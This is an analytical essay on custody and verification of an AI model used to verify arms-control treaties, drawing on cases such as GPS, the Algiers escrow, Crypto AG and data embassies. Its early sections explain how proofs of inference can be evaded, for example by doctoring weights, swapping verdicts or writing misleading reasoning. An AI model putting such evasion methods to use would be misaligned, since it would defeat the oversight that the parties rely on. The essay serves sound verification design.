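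An overhead of 72 times hardly matters for a treaty, though it would ruin a company with millions of customers. Ten thousand pages of laboratory records come to perhaps five million tokens, which FlashProve could cover in about 13 hours on one chip, and Sable in about 34. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, covering all the records would cost less than $100.

The length of the text is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve's published measurements cover 1,024 tokens at a time, or about two pages, and Sable's go up to 16,384, or about 33. A verifier that reads only pieces this short could miss a purchase order on page 40 that makes no sense given page 9,000. A and B could have it write notes on each piece and then read the notes, with a proof for every stage, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would still catch violations.

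Leakage, which affects Sable but not FlashProve, also matters more for large dossiers. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. A dozen dossiers a year, each cut into 305 pieces, would produce about 3,700 proofs annually, so B could reconstruct the verifier's weights in a little over five years. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for public models.

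Song objects that systems like FlashProve prove things about the wrong model. A proof needs an exactly defined calculation, so these systems convert the weights and arithmetic to whole numbers, and the converted model can disagree with the one a company runs. This is a serious problem for a company, but it matters little to A and B, because they can agree that the converted model is the verifier. They would have to accept some loss of accuracy. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the converted 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, although on two newer models the scores in a general-knowledge exam stayed within 1.6 points of the originals.

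Song's own alternative leaves the original model running and proves a random sample of its work. The odds of catching A follow the same formula as for random re-runs. The default threshold for bad computation is 50%, and a matching threshold applies to the generated text, so a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. This check can expose a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but a verdict is one word, and A could run everything honestly and then change NO to YES. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation and still allows that change.

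By default, FlashProve proves only that one token was the model's top choice after a given text. This suits a verifier that answers immediately. If the verifier reasons for several pages first, B also needs a proof of the reasoning. Otherwise, A could write reasoning that leads to the verdict A wants. FlashProve has an optional, looser check on every token, and Sable proves each token exactly.

If the evidence is A's own secret records, B can't check a proof about them because it isn't allowed to see them. A would have to commit to the records as well, and the proof would have to show that the model read the committed ones. Song's design hides a company's private instructions in roughly this way. Even then, B would know only that A had submitted those records, not that they were true.

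Proofs are still the best of B's checks, because they could cover every verdict and B wouldn't have to guess which one A has falsified. But they need more scrutiny first. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove FlashProve's protocol sound, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The code is public, so B's mathematicians could look for gaps.

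### Getting A to answer at all

None of these checks forces A to reply. With a perfect proof system, A can't produce a valid proof for a doctored verdict, but it can still send nothing and falsely report a power cut.

Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and note that it can also count as a sign of a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. With a clear deadline, A would face consequences for stalling, but B would still not have the missing verdict.

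### The example of GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best-known case of the whole world relying on a service that one state controls. The United States built it for its armed forces and let civilians use a second, less accurate signal. From 1990 the US made that signal worse under a policy called selective availability. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong timing data, which put civilian receivers off by up to about 100 metres, while American military receivers had keys that removed the error. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the US temporarily turned the error off because many of its soldiers were carrying civilian receivers.

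President Bill Clinton ended selective availability on 1 May 2000. He added that the United States had shown it could deny the signal region by region if its security required it. In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civil signal worldwide.

Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems rather than wait for that. In February 1999 the European Commission, proposing what became Galileo, argued that Europe's sovereignty and security would be at risk if others controlled the navigation systems on which its safety depended. The Commission also wanted European companies to have a share of a growing market. China's 2016 white paper on its own system, BeiDou, gives national security and economic development as the reasons for building it independently. Galileo opened its first services in 2016, and BeiDou covered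 the whole world by 2020.

Two more dramatic stories deserve less weight. In 2009 a retired Chinese officer told the *South China Morning Post* that China had lost track of two missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, probably because the United States had cut off GPS. The officer called this the humiliation that made China build its own system. But the white paper dates the start of work on BeiDou to 1994, and missiles can go astray for other reasons. Indian newspapers often report that Washington refused India GPS data during the Kargil war with Pakistan in 1999. The civil signal was available everywhere, including there, so a refusal would presumably have concerned the precise military service, which India had never been entitled to. No published American record seems to confirm either story.

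The documented history of GPS is enough to worry a prospective State B. The US openly degraded the signal for a decade, adjusted it when its own army needed it, and stopped when it chose to. Most of Europe was allied with the US and still spent most of two decades building a replacement, and a rival would have stronger reasons to do so.

The GPS analogy is weaker for detecting cheating. Anyone with a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot could measure the GPS error from moment to moment, and the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections while the Air Force was still adding the error. But when the model answers a question about a secret laboratory, B has no known correct answer to compare it with.

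### When one custodian is enough

Single custody still has several advantages. Only one building needs guarding, and nobody has to carry the weights across a border. If A's company built the model, A already has the original, so making A the custodian gives it no new ability. Moving a copy to N, by contrast, would create a second place to steal it from. B also knows that A is responsible if the vault leaks or a proof fails.

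The arrangement may also be adequate if the verifier is used only for advice, as the Georgetown article recommends. B would then treat its output as one lead among many and keep using its own satellites and analysts. B could take it seriously if A's machine reported a violation by A, since A would have had a strong reason to suppress the report, but B would learn almost nothing from a report clearing A unless it came with a proof.

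A and B could also each host one verifier. The one in A would judge A's laboratories and answer B's questions, and the one in B would judge B's laboratories and answer A's questions. Each state's records would stay within its borders. If A stopped its verifier from answering, B would notice and could immediately do the same, which is a reasonable defence against casual obstruction. The arrangement protects much less against a falsified verdict, which B may never notice. It could also fail in a crisis. If A expects the next verdict to expose a secret programme, it may be willing to give up its information about B to stop B from finding out.

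## Escrow with a neutral custodian

If neither rival will accept the other as custodian, they can give the weights to a neutral custodian, N. In escrow, two parties who don't trust each other leave something valuable with a third, who may hand it over only after an agreed event. House buyers do this with deposits. Software customers use it as insurance. The supplier leaves the program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

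Escrow of a verifier can take two forms. In storage escrow, State A's data centre keeps answering queries, while the neutral custodian, N, holds a sealed copy of the weights and releases it if A stops. In operating escrow, N runs the verifier, and States A and B each send N their evidence and get back a YES or a NO.

### From deposit to destruction

If N received the weights in readable form, any technician there could copy them. A and B would therefore encrypt the weights and give N the file without the key. If A holds the key, A can refuse to produce it on the day of release, which makes the deposit worthless. If B holds it, B needs only one disloyal employee at N to obtain the whole model. A second neutral party could hold the key instead, or several could each hold a piece.

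Nobody without the key can tell an encrypted verifier from random numbers, so A and B have to check the deposit before they encrypt it. Engineers from both states could load the weights onto a clean machine, compare their hash with the one in the treaty, run a hundred test dossiers and record the answers. They would then encrypt the file on the same machine and give N a hash of the encrypted version, which N can recompute every month without the key. On release, the engineers decrypt the file, check the first hash and run the test dossiers again. As with custody by one rival, these checks would not reveal any behaviour hidden in the weights beforehand.

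The release condition should be an event that N can observe without interpreting it. "A has broken the treaty" is a bad condition because deciding that is the verifier's job. "A has not answered a valid query for 72 hours" is much better, although B could cut its own cable and then claim that A had stopped answering. N can guard against this if all queries and answers pass through its computers in encrypted form. N can then tell by its own clock who stopped responding, and it can send A a test query before releasing the file. The agreement also needs a rule for doubtful cases. A gains by creating doubt if the rule is to keep the file, and B gains by creating doubt if the rule is to release it.

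Who receives the weights matters even more. If N sends them to B, B permanently has a readable copy that it can use to practise evading the verifier, which gives B a reason to provoke a release. It would be safer for N to respond to A's silence by running the verifier on its own machines, which turns storage escrow into operating escrow without giving B the file.

When A and B replace the verifier, N has to return or destroy the old copy. Inspectors can watch N shred the drives, but they can't be sure that no other copies exist. If N never had the decryption key, A and B can make any leftover copies useless by destroying the key. That works only if nobody has copied the key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

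### What N takes over from the rivals

| Failure | Storage escrow, with A running the verifier | Operating escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A can still copy the weights, and N can too if it gets the key | N can copy the weights |
| Unilateral modification | A can still run a doctored model; N can damage the sealed copy, but the hash would expose this | N can run a doctored model |
| Denial of access | A can stop answering until N steps in; N can refuse to step in | N can stop answering either rival |

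Storage escrow mainly transfers the power to deny access. Operating escrow transfers all three powers to N, although A's company would still have the original weights if it built the model. N would also receive both rivals' evidence in readable form, whereas A, as sole custodian, would see only B's.

Moving the weights to N is worthwhile if N has less reason to cheat than A does. N could also attach a proof like FlashProve's to each verdict, but A and B would still have to trust N not to copy the weights, leak the evidence or switch the machine off.

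### The Algiers Accords

The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981, when they were not on speaking terms. Iran was holding 52 Americans after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. Algeria carried messages between them and on 19 January announced the terms they had accepted, in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The exchange went as follows:

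1. The United States moved Iranian gold, cash and securities into escrow at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the Bank of England had confirmed that it held $7.955 billion, including about 1.63 million ounces of gold valued at $940 million, Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
3. Algeria's government certified that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. On instructions from Algeria's central bank, the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans to Iran, and kept $1.418 billion for other debts and disputed sums. The remaining $2.87 billion was for Iran.

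Before the certification, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, or if the United States gave notice and the 72 hours ran out, the assets would go back to the United States. But if the hostages left during an American notice period, the payment would still go ahead, so the United States couldn't get its people back and then cancel.

The release condition was easy to verify, since anyone at the airport could count the 52 hostages. The parties also had Algeria decide whether the condition had been met, while the Bank of England only held the assets and followed instructions. Britain was a close American ally, but Time reported during the talks that Iran seemed likely to trust the bank because it had loudly protested against the freeze. If A and B can't find a custodian with no ties to either, they may similarly have to settle for one that has openly disagreed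 with the side it is closer to.

The $3.667 billion was more than the Federal Reserve needed, partly because Iran had already paid some of the non-American lenders directly. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), the surplus had grown with interest to $485 million by March 1986, and the two governments were still arguing about it. Iran wanted the money back at once, while the United States said that only negotiations could settle what happened to it. The tribunal rejected any reading of the accords that would let the United States keep unused Iranian funds. For a verifier, the equivalent of this surplus would be backups, test results and retired versions, and A and B should decide in advance what N must do with each.

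Money is easier to escrow than weights because whoever hands it over no longer has it. When the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to New York, its own balance fell by that amount, but N could release the weights and still keep a copy. A custodian who loses money can replace it. The accords also allowed the tribunal to award damages that courts in any country could enforce, but damages would not retrieve a stolen model. The main deposit was in escrow for less than a day before the hostages left, while N would have to guard the weights for years.

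Money is also easier to put conditions on after its release than weights are. In June 2026 the United States and Qatar were working on a plan to release $6 billion in Iranian funds held in Qatar, but only for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, according to The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026). The holder of the funds can refuse to pay for anything else, but N can't restrict the weights to treaty questions once B has them.

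A and B could still use money to make the custody of the weights more reliable. Under the accords, Algeria's central bank had half of certain incoming Iranian funds put into a separate account for paying claims against Iran, until the account held $1 billion. Iran had to replenish the account whenever it fell below $500 million. A could leave a similar deposit with a bank, to be paid to B if A blocked the verifier, which would make stalling expensive. Such arrangements can last. A settlement before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) still relied on the 1981 escrow arrangement for a payment of $70 million.

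The hostage talks had another hidden weakness. Even if Algeria was honest, the United States, one of the rivals, could read its messages and Iran's, because both countries encrypted them with machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. Bobby Ray Inman, who then ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, later said that President Jimmy Carter regularly asked him how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages. Inman could answer about 85% of the time.

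### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF used internal agency histories to reveal that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly owned the company. The Daily Herald also ran the *Post*'s account, as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had reached an understanding with US intelligence in 1951 to limit which countries could buy his best machines. The two agencies bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

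The company made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Rigging sometimes cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The owners wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if found, and anyone tampering with a treaty verifier would want the same kind.

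These figures come mostly from the people who ran the operation and were proud of it. But GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, obtained the CIA history and considered it authentic, though often imprecise and sometimes wrong about Switzerland. GPDel's inquiry, publicly reported in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), also drew on secret files and interviews with 32 current and former federal employees.

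GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The Swiss service used this knowledge to read other countries' messages, and later did so with American consent. Only its chief and one or two colleagues knew at any given time, and they did not tell any defence minister. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions.

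The police had meanwhile been investigating Crypto. In 1977 the company's former head of research told them that it was deliberately weakening machines for export. Swiss specialists took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the police questioned 21 people after Iran had jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months. They closed the case in 1995 without discovering who owned the company. The intelligence service knew, but told them it had no evidence that foreign services were behind the company.

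The Swiss government's reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2021), accepts that the service should have informed political leaders. But it denies that the affair breached the Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality or harmed Switzerland's credibility, noting that hardly any foreign governments reacted. Their silence is weak evidence because, as Swissinfo points out, a government that complained would have been admitting its own negligence.

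Crypto AG was an equipment supplier, not an escrow agent, so its case is most relevant to whoever builds N's vault. The case also shows that a neutral country's reputation can help spies. GPDel observes that companies based in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive as cover.

### What neutrality requires

A neutral custodian should have no stake in the verdict. Trade and alliances are fairly easy to examine, but the Swiss case involved a stake that even the ministers in charge didn't know about. The Swiss service had a reason to protect the arrangement because it gained intelligence and better code-breaking skills from it. If N's intelligence service depends on A for information about terrorism, A may be able to ask it for a favour that N's foreign minister never hears about.

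A law against such favours would help. GPDel judged that Swiss law allowed the Swiss and American intelligence services to work together through a Swiss company to spy on other countries, and that it still does. A and B should therefore want more from N than a general declaration of neutrality. N could make it a crime for its officials to share the weights or the evidence with any intelligence service, and could give inspectors from both rivals access to the people who run the vault. Neither measure is foolproof, but the law would at least give officials a legal reason to refuse a favour.

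N must also be able to keep out both rivals' spies. This would be hard for a small country, given the resources that the draft SL5 standard expects an attacker to have. A and B could contribute money and guards, but if one of them provides most of the security, N becomes a custodian in name only.

The need for N to be able to protect the verifier conflicts with the need for it to have no stake. GPDel argues that the skill needed to check whether a cipher machine is secure can't be separated from the skill needed to break one. A country that can protect the verifier probably has an intelligence service that A and B would like to work with, and that service might like to work with them too. A country with no such service is less likely to be under another state's influence, but it may never notice a theft.

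N's equipment has to be trustworthy too. GPDel found no sign that Crypto AG had ever sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the machines and influence their design. It concluded that such access and influence are possible only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland. Buying from a domestic supplier isn't sufficient, however, because another Swiss company sold insecure devices to the government.

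For a verifier, this condition may be impossible to meet at present. If the rivals were the United States and China, N would probably have to buy its main components from one of them, because American and Chinese companies design most of the leading AI chips. It could buy one machine from each side, run every query on both and investigate any disagreement. Unless the suppliers were secretly working together, this would make it hard for either to falsify a verdict unnoticed, although ordinary rounding could cause some false alarms. But using two machines would increase the risk of theft, because each would hold the weights and a flaw hidden by either supplier could leak them.

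### A state, an organisation or a company

A small state can pass laws, run a police force and guard a building. It also has a reputation to lose, though the Swiss case suggests this deters ministers more than it deters a handful of intelligence officers who expect to keep their secret. Its greatest weakness is that larger countries can put pressure on it. A could threaten N's exports or access to weapons, and one such threat might be enough.

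If the custodian is an international organisation, A and B can both help write its rules and put their own people on its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already handles confidential information from rival governments. But staff from A and B can spy as well as watch each other, and member states can delay the budget. The organisation also has no territory of its own, so its vault must be in some country, whose government might seize or search it.

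A private company could probably set up the service fastest, because it can hire specialists and already knows how to run a data centre. It is also the easiest of the three to buy. Crypto AG cost its secret owners less than $6 million in 1970, and a police investigation failed to identify them. The threat of losing customers may not be enough to keep a company honest. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with Crypto AG after Bühler went public, but Iran, which had arrested him because it suspected the machines, started buying again almost immediately.

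The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. Great powers are likely to be just as suspicious of N, which makes them harder to fool and harder to satisfy. They might accept a division of labour like the one in 1981, with an international organisation deciding whether a release condition has been met and a state guarding the machines. Companies would supply equipment that engineers from both rivals could take apart, but no company would be the custodian. The state running the verifier would still have the readable weights in its building, and A and B would have to trust people there whom neither had chosen.

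## Seizure by the host state and legal inviolability

N's vault stands on the territory of a host state, whose police can enter the building and whose grid powers it. If N is a country, the host is its own government. If N is an international organisation, A and B may trust the host government less than they trust N.

The host state's police could seize the drives that hold the weights, but these would be useless to the host if they were encrypted and the key was elsewhere. In operating escrow, however, the police might seize a running server with readable weights in its memory.

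The host state can also steal the weights secretly. A judge or an intelligence service orders a technician at N to copy the terabyte of weights and forbids the technician to mention it, while the verifier keeps working as before.

The host could also leave the weights alone and cut off what the verifier needs, such as electricity, a network connection or the companies that maintain its machines. If those companies are foreign, their home governments can cut the verifier off too.

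The main legal defence against a host is inviolability, a rule that forbids it to enter, search or seize protected premises, archives or property.

### The rules for embassies and international organisations

The best-known form of legal inviolability protects embassies. Under Article 22 of the 1961 *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the host's agents may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and the host must protect the building against intrusion and damage. The premises and the property in them are immune from search, requisition, and court seizure to secure or pay a debt (attachment and execution). Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable at any time, wherever they are. Denza explains in *Inviolability of the Archives* that the drafters chose the word "inviolable" to convey that the host's own authorities must not interfere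 with the archives and that the host must protect them from others. Under Article 45, the host must continue to respect and protect the premises, property and archives even if the two states go to war.

A and B can't simply borrow these rules, because they protect a mission that represents one state in another. A could keep the weights in its embassy in N's capital, but then A would be the custodian, and B would again have to trust its rival.

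International organisations have their own rules. The model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023) reproduce. Article II contains the relevant provisions:

- **Section 2:** The UN's property and assets are immune from every form of legal process unless the UN waives the immunity, and a waiver never extends to execution.
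- **Section 3:** The UN's premises are inviolable. Its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action".
- **Section 4:** The UN's archives, and all documents that it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are.

Section 3 is broader than Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, which lists four acts. A government that freezes an asset by decree can argue that it has done none of the four, but it has plainly interfered by executive action, which Section 3 covers.

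The 1946 convention covers only the UN, and a similar one from 1947 covers its specialised agencies. According to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), both have often served as models when a government invites a new organisation to set up its headquarters.

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organisation and its host about a particular site. It can deal with cut-offs of public services, which the general conventions barely mention. Section 17 of the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States requires the American authorities to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential US government agencies if an interruption threatens electricity, water or other public services. Section 21 sends disputes to three arbitrators.

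A private company gets none of this. If N is a company, it has ordinary property rights, which a valid court order can override.

### Whether weights are archives or property

Weights fit neither word perfectly. An archive is usually a record of what an institution has done, whereas weights are a working tool. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't define archives, but the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations does, and its definition includes ciphers and codes, which are also tools. That supports treating weights as archives, although nobody seems to have tested the argument in court.

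"Property" is a less reliable category. England's Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that nobody can possess a database in the legal sense, because it isn't a physical object. Section 3 covers only property that belongs to the organisation, so it might not cover weights that A's company owns and licenses to N. Section 4 covers documents that the organisation holds, whoever owns them. It is also better suited to protecting against copying, because an archive is no longer confidential once a stranger has copied it.

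A leak may end the protection. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks was admissible as evidence, partly because the cable was already public.

To avoid most of this argument, A and B should state in their agreement with the host that the weights, the prompt, the logs and the submitted evidence are inviolable archives, whoever owns them, and that copying them is a breach.

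### Who could sue

If only N and the host sign the agreement, only N can start an arbitration, and N may not want to quarrel with the government that guards its building. A and B should therefore sign too. The Vienna Convention won't necessarily give them a way to sue, because the right to take disputes to the International Court of Justice comes from an optional protocol, and the United States withdrew from that protocol in 2018.

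International courts can sometimes help. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers took documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice, which ordered Australia in March 2014 to keep the documents sealed. Australia returned them the following year. But Timor-Leste could sue only because it knew about the raid.

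The Tehran embassy case is the standard example of a judgment that achieved little. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the American hostages and hand back the embassy. Iran ignored the order and released the hostages eight months later under the Algiers escrow deal. By then their captors had pieced together shredded embassy papers, which they published in dozens of volumes.

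### Estonia's data in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning if it loses its servers at home. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the Luxembourg servers are in a data centre that the country's government owns. The two countries signed an agreement on 20 June 2017, and the bill to approve it, *Projet de loi No 7185* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), contains the full text.

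People call the site a data embassy, but Luxembourg's explanatory memorandum says that it is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to it. The agreement's preamble calls the Convention insufficient for hosting data, so the two states wrote their own rules. Under Article 8, Luxembourg's own law supplements international and EU law. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, therefore overstated Estonia's position when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

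Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and bars Luxembourg's officials from entering unless Estonia consents. Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the site as well as it protects its own. Article 5 gives the equipment immunity from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats all data and information systems that Estonia stores there as Estonian archives and lets Estonia encrypt its communications. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and if the parties can't agree on them, the president of the International Court of Justice can choose them.

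A verifier would need more protection than this agreement provides. Article 3 presumes Estonia's consent in a fire or similar emergency, so a false alarm would give officials a legal reason to enter, and the agreement doesn't require them to report what they did inside. It also gives individuals no immunity, which leaves a technician exposed to pressure. It promises premises in "full working condition" but doesn't specifically guarantee electricity. After an interruption beyond anyone's control, it gives communications the same priority as an embassy's.

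Either Estonia or Luxembourg can leave the agreement on 24 months' notice, which is far longer than it takes to move a terabyte of data. At least one other state, Monaco, has copied the arrangement and opened its own site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. But Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has little to gain from Estonia's land registry. So although the agreement is a good template for the wording of a treaty, it is weak evidence of how a host would behave if it badly wanted the data.

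### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The reserve is for member states that can't get supplies elsewhere. According to the IAEA, its legal framework consists of an agreement with the host state, a technical agreement and a contract with the plant. The agreement with the host state is closer to what A and B need than the Estonian agreement is, because an international organisation owns dangerous material in a state that must not take it.

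Under Article IV of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, its property is immune from confiscation and other interference, and its archives, which include computer data under Article I, are inviolable. Kazakh officials need the director general's consent to reach the uranium, except for safety inspections, the plant's agreed work and emergencies. The plant must record each of these visits and report it to the IAEA. The IAEA can add its own locks and seals under Article II(5) and its own monitoring equipment under Article XIV(4).

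Article VII of the agreement also provides for electricity, water and high-speed internet. If the supply is at risk, Kazakhstan must treat the IAEA's needs like those of its most important government institutions. If a Kazakh breach ends the agreement and forces the bank to leave, Kazakhstan generally pays for the move. Disputes go to arbitration under Article XVIII. The agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one party gives at least a year's notice, so the deadline for refusing a second term passed in January 2026.

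Kazakhstan can't control everything the bank depends on. It is landlocked, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that the agency's board approved a transit agreement along with the host agreement. A verifier in N would similarly depend on every country its cables cross.

Kazakhstan's record has apparently earned it some trust. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that the country has come up as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. But uranium is much easier to supervise than weights. The bank holds at most 60 cylinders, which inspectors can count, weigh and seal. Someone could copy the terabyte of weights three times during a forty-minute safety inspection, and the log entry for the inspection would still be accurate.

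### Venezuela's gold and the question of who may give orders

The Bank of England has stored Venezuelan gold since 2008, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. It holds 31 tonnes, worth about $4 billion. Venezuela still can't withdraw the gold, even though British law shields a foreign central bank's property from creditors and nobody has confiscated any of it.

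In early 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, instead of Nicolás Maduro, as Venezuela's president. Both sides appointed people to run the country's central bank, and the Bank of England left the courts to decide whose instructions it should follow. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts must accept their government's view of who is a foreign head of state. Immunity protects a state's property but doesn't settle who speaks for the state, so it was of little use to Maduro.

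US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but Britain didn't recognise the new leadership under Delcy Rodríguez either. In August, Rodríguez's side reached a deal with representatives of the old opposition-led parliament (IntelliNews, *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts*). By September the two sides were reportedly close to moving Venezuela's gold from the Bank of England to New York, but the Bank said it needed a further court order to act (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*). On 28 October Rodríguez said, "Enough with the excuses" (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). She told her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin proceedings (De La Cruz, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, 2026). A month later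 the gold still needed a court order (Cedar News, *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth over $4 billion*, 2026).

This amounts to nearly eight years of denied access, all of it public and most of it supervised by judges. The Estonian agreement leaves room for the same argument, because if Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorised representative after the agreement ends, it must protect the data and release it only to a "legal representative". A and B could reduce the risk by giving access to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key, instead of to "the government of A". N then wouldn't have to decide who governed A, though a coup might put A's key in the wrong hands. N should also have to keep answering both sides during any dispute about recognition.

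### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. Before 2022, Russia's central bank kept a large part of its foreign reserves there, relying on the immunity that international custom and Belgian law give to central banks. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions involving the central bank's reserves, which immobilised roughly €210 billion across the EU, most of it at Euroclear.

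The EU's legal position depends on the difference between freezing an asset and taking it. Russia still owns the reserves, and the EU's defenders argue that central bank immunity protects them from courts and creditors, but not from a freeze imposed by regulation. Russia calls the freeze theft. Since 2024 the EU has used the profits that Euroclear earns on the frozen cash to support Ukraine, arguing that these profits don't belong to Russia.

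Euroclear obeyed the freeze but publicly warned against confiscation, which could scare away its other customers. Belgium feared having to repay Russia if the measure proved illegal. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended, ending the need to renew it every six months. But its leaders dropped a plan to use the reserves to fund a loan to Ukraine and agreed to borrow €90 billion instead. By then Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles. At the start of 2026 the reserves were still frozen and still legally belonged to Russia.

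The EU was helping one side in a war, so it was not a neutral host. Still, the case suggests that legal immunity and fear of retaliation can make a government hesitate to confiscate property even when it feels entitled to. But neither stopped the EU from making the property useless to its owner for years. N could do the same to a verifier by leaving the weights in place and forbidding anyone to run them. The broad wording of Section 3 of the UN convention would at least make that a clear breach.

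### The subpoenas for SWIFT's data

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. Until the end of 2009 it kept the messages in two mirrored data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. European privacy law and SWIFT's own promises of confidentiality protected the data, but as a company SWIFT had no inviolability.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served SWIFT with a series of subpoenas for messages held at the American centre. SWIFT couldn't easily pick out individual suspects' payments, so it complied by handing over messages in bulk, and the Treasury searched its own copy. SWIFT negotiated some limits: the Treasury could search only for links to terrorism, outside auditors checked the searches, and SWIFT's own staff could stop them. A few central banks knew about the programme, but most customers didn't until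 American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken the law, but it closed the case in 2008 without sanctions. SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay in Europe. The Treasury then needed Europe's help to get them. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States that took effect in August 2010, the EU police agency Europol checks each American request. Since 2015 the agreement has renewed each year unless one side gives notice, and neither appears to have done so.

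SWIFT made the copy for American officials under a legal order, so they did not have to break into a building. Its service continued to work normally. The backup centre that protected SWIFT against a disaster had also put all its data within reach of a second government.

### The International Criminal Court and its software

The International Criminal Court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises and archives inviolable. The United States has never joined the court and isn't bound by that agreement. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the Treasury added the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to people on that list.

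In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns one official and the second the court as a whole, but they leave it unclear who disconnected Khan.

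The court changed software suppliers to protect itself. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German government owns. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions were still in force at the start of 2026, which gave the court good reason to finish the switch.

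The host did nothing wrong here, and a better headquarters agreement wouldn't have helped, because the host can promise N electricity but can't promise that A's government will let A's companies repair N's servers. A and B would have to make that promise themselves. N should also keep spare machines and avoid software that stops working when its maker withdraws a licence.

### Why a secret order to copy is the hardest to deter

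Inviolability protects best against open seizure, because everyone can see the breach and knows who committed it, and the host jeopardises its relations with every other business and organisation that relies on its promises. Tehran shows that these risks don't always deter a host, but the EU's long hesitation over Russia's reserves suggests that they matter. Inviolability protects less well against a cut-off, which a host can present as a sanction, a court case or a power failure, and which a supplier's government can impose from abroad. A and B would at least notice a cut-off and could start looking for another host.

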